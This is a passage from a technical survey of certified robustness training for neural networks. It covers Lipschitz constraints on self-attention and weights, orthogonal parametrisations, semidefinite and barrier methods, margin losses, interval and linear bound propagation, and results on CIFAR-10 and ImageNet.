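The product rule fails for ordinary self-attention, the central component of transformers, because the layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. The layer takes a list of vectors, called tokens, and replaces each one with a weighted average of all the tokens after they are multiplied by a weight matrix. The averaging weights come from a softmax over the inner products between tokens, so the input determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

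Suppose there are three tokens, the single numbers 0, R and −R, and all the weight matrices are 1. The first token has an inner product of zero with every token, so all three receive equal attention weight and its output is 0. Raising the first token slightly shifts attention weight from −R to R, and its output rises at a rate of (2R² + 1)/3. The rate is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100, so no constant bounds it for every R.

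A bound does exist if every token stays within a ball of fixed radius. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the constant grows no faster than about the square root of the number of tokens, and that it grows about that fast over a certain range of lengths. Luo and colleagues give an explicit formula for the bound. For a ball of radius 1 and weight matrices scaled so that their factors in the formula are 1, the bound is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. Even at 100 tokens, multiplying the bound over 12 layers would give about 10^19, so the certified radius would be too small to be useful.

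*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, the tokens at R and −R then receive weights proportional to e^(−R²), which shrink much faster than R² grows. At R = 10, the first token's output changes almost exactly as much as the token itself. The paper proves that the layer has a finite Lipschitz constant if the query and key weights, the two matrices that prepare the tokens for comparison, are equal, but it may not if these weights are arbitrary. Brau and colleagues point out that the bound still worsens as the sequence gets longer.

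Brau and colleagues describe two other approaches. One rescales the attention scores during training. The other, an architecture called LipsFormer, replaces every component that lacks a finite Lipschitz constant. It compares tokens by a scaled cosine of the angle between them. It also replaces layer normalisation with a step that only centres each token's entries, because layer normalisation can magnify changes without limit when those entries are nearly equal. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

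## Imposing conditions on the weights during training

An ordinary gradient step can move the weights outside the required limits, so a training method must either correct the weights afterwards or use steps that keep them within the limits. Most methods require every layer to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network's Lipschitz constant L is at most the product of the layers' constants, so L ≤ 1 and the certified radius is the score margin divided by √2.

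A weight matrix meets this requirement if none of its singular values exceeds 1. Many methods aim for an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values all equal 1. With orthogonal or nearly orthogonal weights, the product of the spectral norms can be a tight bound on L, as Hu, Hu and Fredrikson explain in *LipNeXt* (2026). These are the main choices:

| Choice | What one update does | Main cost | Does the condition hold exactly? |
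|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Takes an ordinary step on the loss plus a term that favours orthogonal weights | A few matrix products per layer | No, only nearly |
| Map | Takes an ordinary step on free parameters, which a formula turns into weights | Computing the formula and its gradient at every step | Yes, unless the formula uses an approximation |
| Steps along the orthogonal matrices | Multiplies each weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix close to the identity | Up to five matrix products per layer | Yes, apart from small errors that need regular correction |
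| Alternating directions | Trains the weights, then solves a semidefinite program for an admissible copy | A program that grows quickly with the network | Only for the copy |
| Barrier | Takes an ordinary step on a loss that becomes infinite at the limit | One matrix decomposition | Yes, if no step jumps over the limit |

### A penalty on the distance from orthogonality

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add this penalty to the loss for every weight matrix W:

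(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on the penalty alone, with the right step size, replaces W with

W (I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

The correction changes each singular value σ of the weight matrix to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Repeating it changes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. This is a standard algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix.

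Every step on the classification loss moves W away from orthogonality again, and there is time for only a few corrections between steps, so the final weights are only close to orthogonal. Computing the spectral norms after training and dividing by their product still gives a valid certificate, but small excesses compound. If 20 layers each have a spectral norm of 1.05, the product is 2.65, and every certified radius shrinks by that factor.

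### A map from free parameters to admissible weights

Another approach is to train an unrestricted matrix θ and compute the layer's weights as W = Φ(θ), where the map Φ produces only admissible weights. Gradient descent then needs no changes, since it updates θ using gradients backpropagated through Φ.

The Cayley transform is one such map:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, where A = θ − θᵀ.

The matrix A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), so the transpose of W is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Since I − A and I + A commute, WᵀW = I.

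For example, let θ have rows (3, 2.5) and (2, 7). Then:

- A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0).
- I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1).
- (I + A)⁻¹ has rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8).
- Their product W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6).

The rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular, so W is orthogonal. It rotates the plane by 53 degrees. If a gradient step changes the rows of θ to (3, 2.6) and (1.9, 7), the 0.5 in A becomes 0.7, and W becomes a rotation by 70 degrees. No step can make W stretch anything. The transform leaves out some orthogonal matrices: in two dimensions it never gives a reflection, and it approaches a half-turn only as the entries of A go to infinity.

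The matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …, also turns a skew-symmetric A into an orthogonal matrix. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) use a fixed number of its terms, so the result is only approximately orthogonal. If A has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + a⁴/4), which is 1.008 for a = 0.5 but 2.24 for a = 2. SOC also computes the series for every input, which makes the trained network slower.

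Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid the series with the map

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is a free matrix with more rows than columns. This reverses the directions that V spans and leaves the perpendicular ones alone. If V is the single column (1, 2), then W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which is a reflection. The matrix to invert is only as large as the number of columns in V, so the map takes less time and memory than most. But W is always symmetric, so one such layer can't produce the rotation in the Cayley example, though two in a row can. V must not be square either, because W is then −I whatever V contains, and the layer learns nothing.

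Lai and colleagues also tested LOT, a map that needs an iterative method to compute a matrix square root. LOT produced layers that weren't orthogonal when started from a common random initialisation.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) only guarantee singular values of at most 1. AOL divides each column of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of θᵀθ. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, and the resulting matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41. This matrix never magnifies a change, but it shrinks some changes by more than half. According to Hu and colleagues, AOL layers usually end up nearly orthogonal after training.

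Sandwich layers include the activation function. An extended Cayley transform produces the weights on both sides of the activation together, so the matrix inequality from the previous section holds by construction. Training can therefore use that tighter condition without solving a semidefinite program.

Making the small kernel of a convolution orthogonal doesn't make the whole convolution orthogonal. However, the Fourier transform splits a convolution into one block per frequency, as in the proof for random convolutional networks, and the map can then be applied to each block. Each layer must then compute a Fourier transform and its inverse, even after training.

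Every map adds computation to every training step. In a typical case, *LipSSD* (2026) reports that an object detector with constrained layers takes about twice as long to train as the ordinary detector but runs no slower once trained, because the final weights can go into standard convolutional layers.

### Steps along the orthogonal matrices

It's also possible to start with orthogonal weights and change the update rule so that they stay orthogonal. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The update is

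W ← W exp(−αS), where S = ½(WᵀG − GᵀW),

and α is the step size. S is skew-symmetric, so the exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with W. If W is a two-by-two rotation, the update changes only its angle. The part of the gradient that would stretch W drops out.

The exponential generally takes a lot of computation, but Hu and colleagues point out that large networks train with small steps, for which a few terms of its series are enough. With a = 0.01 in the example above, the error from stopping after A²/2 is about one part in a billion. LipNeXt uses two to four terms beyond I, depending on the size of the step, and computes the full exponential only for large steps.

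Small errors still accumulate, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), LipNeXt computes the singular value decomposition W = UΣVᵀ and replaces W with UVᵀ, the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this reset, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3% in one test.

Brau and colleagues know of no update of this kind that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt has no convolution kernels and instead mixes information between positions by shifting some channels of the image by one pixel in each of four directions. Without the shifts, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 drops from 85.0% to 62.2%.

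Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all lengths only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The theorem is easiest to understand in one dimension. If a kernel has several non-zero entries, a copy of it can be shifted until only the first non-zero entry of one overlaps the last of the other. Preserving lengths requires the product of these two entries to be zero, which is impossible because neither is zero.

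The theorem holds only if the image is sufficiently larger than the kernel, a condition missing from the paper's statement of it. In an image with three positions, for instance, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all lengths. The omission doesn't affect LipNeXt, which can use shifts whether or not other kernels would work.

### Solving the constrained problem directly

The methods so far control each layer separately. The matrix inequality covers the whole network and gives tighter bounds, but it's harder to maintain during training.

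Pauli and colleagues use the alternating direction method of multipliers, which keeps two copies of the weights, W and W̄. Each round has three steps:

- Train W by backpropagation on the classification loss, plus terms that keep it close to W̄.
- Solve a semidefinite program for the W̄ that satisfies the matrix inequality and stays close to W.
- Update a matrix of multipliers Y by adding ρ(W − W̄), so that a persistent gap between the copies becomes more costly.

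The second step can either enforce a chosen limit on L or include L² in the objective. When it enforces a limit, the guarantee holds throughout training, but only for W̄. If the two copies still differ at the end, W̄ is the network to use and test.

Their experiments penalised L² and compared the result with ordinary training and with a standard penalty on the squared weights. One task had points in the plane from three classes, and the other was MNIST, with images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and a hidden layer of 50 neurons:

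| Task | Method | Test accuracy | Bound on L | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points in the plane | Ordinary | 88.66% | 242 | 13 s |
| | Squared weights | 86.10% | 69.5 | 17 s |
| | Matrix inequality | 90.56% | 67.2 | 531 s |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| | Squared weights | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| | Matrix inequality | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On MNIST, the method reduced the bound by a factor of 11 with almost no loss of accuracy, while the simpler penalty lowered accuracy by six percentage points for a similar bound. But training took 45 times as long, and the network was very small.

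Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, replaced the semidefinite program with a logarithmic barrier. Their condition is that a matrix M has only positive eigenvalues, and they enforced it by adding −ρ log det M to the loss. For a network with a single weight, f(x) = wx, and a limit of L = 1, M has rows (1, w) and (w, 1), so its determinant is 1 − w². The slope of the barrier is 2ρw/(1 − w²), so training moves w back more strongly as it approaches 1. The slope is 1.3ρ at w = 0.5 and 99.5ρ at w = 0.99.

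Training has to start within the limit, which is easy because small enough weights always satisfy it. After each step, a Cholesky decomposition of M checks the condition, since it succeeds only if all of M's eigenvalues are positive. The same decomposition provides the gradient, so the check takes no extra computation. The method can also train the matrix T, which the earlier method had to fix in advance.

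On points in the plane, with a limit of 50 on L, they averaged the results over 20 starts:

| Method | Test accuracy | Bound on L | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 10,780 | 1 |
| Projection after every step | 90.2% | 48.3 | 7.4 |
| Alternating directions | 85.1% | 46.1 | 78.7 |
| Barrier, training T as well | 90.3% | 43.9 | 1.15 |

On MNIST, the barrier method took 1.7 times as long as ordinary training, and alternating directions took 104 times as long. Their accuracies, 98.2% and 88.3% respectively, aren't comparable because the barrier network had a bound of 16.7 and the alternating-directions network had a much stricter bound of 7.8.

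ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, propose two further methods. Lip-Loop changes variables so that the matrix inequality becomes convex in all the unknowns at once. On MNIST it reached 97.1% accuracy with a bound of 9.8, compared with 97.2% and 16.9 for the barrier. It still solves a semidefinite program whose cost grows with the cube of the number of neurons.

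Their second method, RS-LMI, is meant for large networks. It replaces the inequality for the whole network with a separate condition for each layer, and turns these conditions into a penalty. This is faster, but separate conditions only give the looser bound from the product of the spectral norms. RS-LMI also checks each layer only on a few random combinations of directions, so its bound holds only with high probability. These combinations stay fixed during training, so the weights might grow in directions that the check misses. It would be prudent to compute the true spectral norms after training.

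ul Abdeen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with this method to 83% accuracy and a bound of 13.6, using 0.24 gigabytes of memory where LipDiff, an earlier method, needed 60. They also trained an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to 63% accuracy. But its bound on L was about 65,000, so even a certified radius of 0.14 would require a score margin of about 13,000. The constraint is now cheap enough for networks of this size, but the resulting bound is useless for certification.

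### Why a small constant is not enough

Certified radii can be tiny even when L = 1. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change its answers or violate the bound L ≤ 1, but it makes every certified radius 1,000 times smaller. The radii are still correct, but the constraint doesn't make them large, so the loss function has to.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss, rewards a large score margin but quickly loses interest in margins it already counts as safe, and a parameter called the temperature determines when. With two classes, the loss pushes on a score margin M with a strength of

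1 / (1 + e^(M/t)),

where t is the temperature. Suppose M = 0.1 and L = 1, so that the certified radius is 0.07, half of a budget of 36/255 (about 0.14). At t = 0.01 the strength is 0.00005, and training all but stops enlarging the margin. At t = 1 it is 0.48. As *LiST* (2026) makes explicit, changing the temperature implicitly changes the network's Lipschitz constant. A higher temperature usually improves certified accuracy at large radii and lowers ordinary accuracy.

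Several losses aim directly at the score margin that the budget requires, √2 Lε, which is 0.2 in the example.

- The hinge loss is max(0, √2 Lε − M). It is 0.1 when M = 0.1, and zero once M reaches 0.2.
- An offset subtracts √2 Lε from the score of the true class before computing cross-entropy. In the example, the loss then treats the margin of 0.1 as −0.1, and even at t = 0.01 it pushes with almost full strength.
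- GloRo adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε. If the top two scores are 1.0 and 0.9, the extra class gets 1.1 and wins. If they are 1.0 and 0.7, it gets 0.9 and loses, so the answer is certified. Ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes then trains for certification as well as accuracy.
- EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the offset for each input according to which rival classes are close.

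Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every training example a large margin. They prove a lower bound on the average margin loss that rises as the capacity falls. The loss should therefore not waste capacity on examples that are already safe. One earlier method wastes it by subtracting γ · max(M, 0) from cross-entropy, where M is the margin. This term rewards extra margin equally however large M already is, and does nothing for misclassified examples. Their logit-annealing loss gives less reward for increasing margins that are already well past the target, which leaves more capacity for the other examples.

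### Certified accuracy in 2026

The best published results come from LipNeXt, and nothing since appears to have beaten them. Hu and colleagues compare it with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. All budgets here are Euclidean, for pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images in training | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
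| Cayley | 21 million | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| BRONet (block reflectors) | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

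These budgets are small. A change of Euclidean size 36/255 can alter one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.65 of a step each.

On ImageNet, LipNeXt is far larger than its predecessors:

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
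| BRONet | 86 million | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At a budget of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 percentage points higher than BRONet's when neither uses generated images. It is only half a point higher than that of the BRONet that uses them, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters. LipNeXt has a clearer advantage over LiResNet at a budget of 1, though LiResNet is also much smaller.

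Large networks with constrained weights are now practical to train. A LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 graphics processors, compared with 10.5 for BRONet. LipNeXt trains with 16-bit numbers, while BRONet's Fourier transforms need high-precision complex numbers. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

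The choice of map seems to have little effect on certified accuracy. With generated images, seven earlier methods, including Cayley, SOC, LOT and block reflectors, all certified between 76.4% and 78.3% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, with 59 to 83 million parameters. An engineer can therefore choose among them mainly by speed, memory and numerical stability.

### What more data buys

Generated images affected certified accuracy more than the choice of map did. They raised it by 6 points at 36/255 and by almost 12 at 108/255 for the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. The images come from diffusion models trained on the original data.

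Larger networks need the extra data most. Without it, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters improved its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered its certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, where a network's robustness on the training images no longer carries over to new ones.

Prach and Lampert, cited by Brau and colleagues, found that doubling the training set on CIFAR-10 adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy, so each further gain of that size takes twice as much data as the last.

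### Comparison with adversarial training

Adversarial training does not certify robustness, but it generally gives the best measured robustness. Brau and colleagues report a record accuracy under attack of 74% on CIFAR-10, from a network trained on 300 million generated images using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. A scaling law from the same work predicts a ceiling of about 90%, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to approach.

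This 74% isn't directly comparable with LipNeXt's 81.7%, because the budgets are very different. The 74% record is for changes of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a Euclidean size of 1.74, about 12 times LipNeXt's budget of 36/255. Conversely, a Euclidean certificate for 36/255 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 0.65/255 in the maximum norm. The 74% is therefore for a much harder test in most respects, although LipNeXt's budget allows larger changes to a single value.

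Even at the same budget, accuracy under attack would be an upper limit on robust accuracy, and certified accuracy would be a lower limit. A fair comparison would run the same attacks on both networks in the same norm, and report certified accuracy separately.

The two methods aren't exclusive. *LipSSD* found that adversarial training improved its constrained detector further.

### Does the constraint cost accuracy?

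If the classes are well separated, requiring L ≤ 1 doesn't in principle prevent accurate classification, because the distance-based score described earlier meets this requirement and makes no errors. The common objection that a network with L ≤ 1 is too rigid to be accurate then depends on whether the given kind of network can represent such a score.

Ordinary ReLU networks with a norm limit on each layer have trouble even with the absolute value. The natural construction is

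|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

which needs a column (1, −1) and a row (1, 1), each with spectral norm √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, so half the slope is lost. In general, as Brau and colleagues note, such networks can't represent the absolute value without shrinking the gradient.

GroupSort solves this by sorting small groups of numbers, as MaxMin does with pairs. A GroupSort network can compute |x| exactly with two weight matrices of norm 1. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, sorting puts the larger first, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in 2019 that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any scalar Lipschitz function, but their result is for the maximum norm and doesn't transfer directly to Euclidean distance.

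ReLU also works in residual networks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study layers of the form

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

which never magnify a change. In one dimension, W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 2 give x − 2ReLU(x), which is −|x| with no loss of slope. With two inputs, W = (−1, 1)/√2 and τ = 2, the layer outputs the larger input and then the smaller.

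This is the main step in their proof. Any continuous function made of flat pieces is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, and if its Lipschitz constant is at most 1, each linear function's constant is too. The layers can therefore build it exactly. The small network is an example, since its score is min(max(x, 0), 1) − 1/2. Functions of this kind can approximate any scalar function with L ≤ 1 arbitrarily well on a bounded region, so residual networks can too.

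The first version of the theorem allows unlimited width and depth. It doesn't restrict the first layer's weights as long as the whole network has L ≤ 1. Published networks of this type usually limit that layer's norm to 1, and the proof doesn't cover that case. A second version needs a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. It sets explicit limits on every layer and adds linear layers between them.

Murari and colleagues only partly cover networks with several outputs, because the approximating networks may then have L above 1. Their theorems therefore answer the objection for two classes but not for ten. The theorems also don't bound the depth of the networks or show that training finds the right weights.

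Much of the lost accuracy comes from the radius used in training. The two ImageNet versions of LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters satisfy the same constraint, but the one trained for a radius of 36/255 has an ordinary accuracy of 57.0%, while the one trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0%. Among the CIFAR-10 networks trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255 and the lowest ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training involves a similar trade-off. The loss also depends on the task. *LipSSD* was competitive on two data sets, including one of road scenes, but fell short of the ordinary detector on Pascal VOC, which is more varied.

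### Common mistakes and how to spot them

An engineer should plot more than the loss. Ordinary accuracy, certified accuracy at the target budget and the largest spectral norm of any layer are all cheap to compute, and together they distinguish problems that look alike in the loss alone. These are the patterns to expect:

| Mistake | Pattern during training | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with a low temperature and no offset | Loss falls close to zero and ordinary accuracy is good, but certified accuracy stays low | Add an offset or raise the temperature |
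| Offset too large for the network | Loss levels off at a high value, and accuracy is low even on training images | Lower the offset or enlarge the network |
| Stopping too early | All the accuracies are still rising at the end | Train for longer |
| Too little data for the network's size | Certified accuracy keeps rising on training images but falls on test images | Add generated images |
| Too few terms in the exponential, or no reset | The largest spectral norm drifts above 1 | Use more terms or reset more often |
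| Barrier steps too long | The Cholesky decomposition fails and the loss becomes undefined | Shorten the steps |

Constrained networks can need more training than ordinary ones, so comparing the two after equal training time exaggerates the accuracy lost to the constraint. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) compares them after 50 epochs each. The constrained networks reached 76% to 77% on CIFAR-10, and the paper attributes part of the accuracy loss to slower convergence, which is visible in the loss curves.

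Low numerical precision can cause sudden failures rather than gradual ones. Hu and colleagues found that LiResNet, which estimates each block's Lipschitz constant and penalises the product, occasionally overflowed when they trained it on ImageNet with 16-bit numbers, so they had to use 32-bit numbers.

When training with alternating directions, the distance between W and W̄ is the quantity to monitor. If it levels off above zero, the accuracy of W and the bound for W̄ belong to two different networks, and reporting them together overstates the result.

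## Training on bounds computed for each input

A global Lipschitz constant reflects the network's steepest slope anywhere, including in regions far from any image. Training can instead use a bound computed for each training input x. Computing the true class's smallest lead over each rival across all inputs within the budget takes too long to do exactly, so practical methods use a lower bound on that lead. The bound is a formula in the weights, so gradient descent can raise it. Once it is positive for every rival, no adversarial example for x exists within the budget.

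The usual loss puts these bounds into cross-entropy. If m_j is the lower bound on the lead over rival j, the loss is

log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)).

Cross-entropy falls as the correct class's leads over the other classes grow, so computing it from lower bounds on those leads gives an upper bound on the loss at the worst altered input. Adversarial training instead uses the loss at an altered input that an attack finds, which can be lower than this worst-case loss but not higher.

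### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. Suppose entry j of a layer's input lies within r_j of a centre c_j. A weighted sum w·x + b then differs from its value at the centre by Σ w_j δ_j, where each δ_j is at most r_j in size. The sum is largest when every δ_j equals r_j and has the same sign as w_j, which gives Σ |w_j| r_j. For a whole layer,

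new centre = Wc + b, new half-width = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so limits l and u become ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). A budget in the maximum norm is already a box of this kind, with every r_j equal to ε.

Take the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1/2 at x = 2, with a budget of r. For r up to 1, the first neuron's output lies between 2 − r and 2 + r, and the second's between 1 − r and 1 + r. The lower bound on the score is

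(2 − r) − (1 + r) − 1/2 = 0.5 − 2r.

The bound is positive only for r below 0.25, so the certified radius is a sixth of the true margin of 1.5. The bound is loose because it combines the first neuron's output at x = 2 − r with the second's at x = 2 + r, although x can't have both values at once.

The looseness depends on the weights as well as the function. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − 1/2 has the same decision boundary. At x = 2, its second neuron outputs zero for every r below 2, so the interval bound is 1.5 − r, which certifies every radius below the true margin. Training on interval bounds can favour weights like these. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a result by Mao and colleagues that interval training tightens the bounds, while other training methods don't.

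### Linear relaxation

A linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input by bounding its output between two lines. Stable neurons are already linear. If the weighted sum z of an unstable neuron ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle used in branch and bound:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. CROWN, a widely used relaxation, takes α = 1 if u is greater than −l, and α = 0 otherwise.

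The method computes a lower bound on the score by working backward from the output. It replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its lower line and each neuron that has a negative one with its upper line, layer by layer, until only the input remains. It uses the input's range only at the end, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel.

In the small network, both neurons are active for r up to 1, x cancels, and the bound is exactly 1/2. For r between 1 and 2, the second neuron is unstable, with l = 1 − r and u = 1 + r. The score is then at least

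x − (1 + r)(x − 2 + r) / (2r) − 1/2.

This expression rises with x, so it is smallest at x = 2 − r, where the middle term is zero and the bound is 1.5 − r. The relaxation therefore certifies every radius below 1.5, the true margin. It is exact here because the upper line touches the ReLU graph at the worst input. In a larger network, the worst input usually falls where the line lies above the graph, so the bound is loose.

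### Why looser bounds can train better networks

Tighter bounds certify more inputs of a given network, but training with them can produce a network with lower certified robust accuracy. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) compares several kinds of bound for training the same MNIST network against perturbations of up to 0.3. Training with interval bounds reached a certified robust accuracy of 86.8%, while training with CROWN reached only 70.2%, although CROWN certifies far more inputs of an ordinarily trained network than interval bounds do.

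A relaxation that is provably tighter than intervals did worse in the experiment, at 83.7%. The cause must lie in the optimisation. If one bound is always at least as tight as another, the best weights for the looser bound certify at least as many inputs under the tighter one, so a perfect optimiser could never do worse with the tighter bound.

Jovanović and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that some relaxations make the loss discontinuous. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum z ranges from −1 to u. CROWN's lower line is 0 for u = 0.99 but z for u = 1.01, so a tiny change in the weights can drop the lower bound at z = −1 from 0 to −1, and the gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. The second is that other relaxations are continuous but very sensitive to the weights, so the gradient is reliable only for very small steps. Attempts to improve one of these properties often made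 another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes the jumps.

Training on tighter bounds sometimes gives better networks than training on looser ones. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, found that the tightest relaxation they tried gave the best networks for Euclidean budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for a maximum-norm budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

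### Losses between the attack and the bound

Pure interval training costs a lot of ordinary accuracy, because the network has to make even an overly pessimistic bound positive. Adversarially trained networks are more accurate, but verifiers can rarely certify them. Recent methods therefore mix the two losses. MTL-IBP uses

(1 − α) · (loss at an attacked input) + α · (interval loss).

For the small network at x = 2 with a budget of 0.5, the score is 0.5 at every allowed input, so the attack loss is log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 0.474. The interval bound on the score is −0.5, which gives a loss of 0.974. With α = 0.01 the mixed loss is 0.479, so the pessimistic bound has little influence.

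CC-IBP mixes the leads before computing the loss. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box around an attacked input, inside the full perturbation set. All of these losses can be lower than the loss at the worst altered input, so a low value does not certify robustness. A complete verifier has to check the network after training.

The best α depends strongly on the budget. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) used an α of 0.004 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, and 0.5 at 8/255. When Melis and colleagues lowered α for a similar loss on TinyImageNet, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack rose throughout. Certified accuracy rose at first, but fell sharply once the interval term became too weak to keep the network verifiable.

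### Raising the budget gradually

At the start of training, interval bounds are far too wide to be useful. An affine layer with 100 inputs and random weights of standard deviation 0.1 makes intervals about eight times wider, and the widening compounds from layer to layer. Most methods therefore start with smaller weights and a perturbation budget of zero.

De Palma's schedule starts with one epoch of ordinary training, then raises the perturbation budget to its target over 80 epochs. Training continues at the full budget, for a total of 160 epochs when the target is 2/255 and 260 when it is 8/255. In a common version, the budget grows exponentially for the first quarter of the increase and linearly after that.

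The schedule can also depend on the network's progress. *BernBRS* (2026), which trains networks with polynomial activations, starts at a tenth of the target budget. After each epoch it multiplies the budget by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise, so reaching the target takes at least 11 epochs. The 80% threshold would be too high for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where no published network certifies close to 80% of images, so training would never stay at that budget. *BernBRS* also measures certified accuracy on test images when adjusting the budget, which makes the final test results optimistic. Using a separate validation set would avoid this.

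If the budget rises too fast, training may switch most neurons off. A neuron whose weighted sum ranges from −1 to 3 passes on an interval of width 3. Lowering its bias by 3 makes its output always zero, which removes the width but also any information the neuron carried. If a whole layer is inactive for every input, the network gives all inputs the same scores. With ten equally common classes, the loss then levels off at about 2.30 (ln 10) and accuracy at 10%.

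The share of neurons that stay inactive over the whole perturbation set is worth logging. If it climbs as the budget rises, raising the budget more slowly is the obvious thing to try. Batch normalisation before each ReLU also helps keep active and inactive neurons in balance.

### What retuning changed in 2026

Papers on certified training usually report one configuration per method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, 2026) compared whole Pareto fronts, the configurations for which neither accuracy can improve without lowering the other. They gave each of four methods 300 automatic tuning trials per benchmark, then ran α,β-CROWN on the best networks.

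Much of the apparent progress came from better tuning. CROWN-IBP, an older method that combines intervals with a CROWN bound on the last layer, had a best published certified accuracy of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Better tuning raised this to 60.9%, which halved the gap to MTL-IBP. SABR and MTL-IBP remained ahead; SABR was better at high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the joint front, including plain IBP from 2018. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this budget has stalled.

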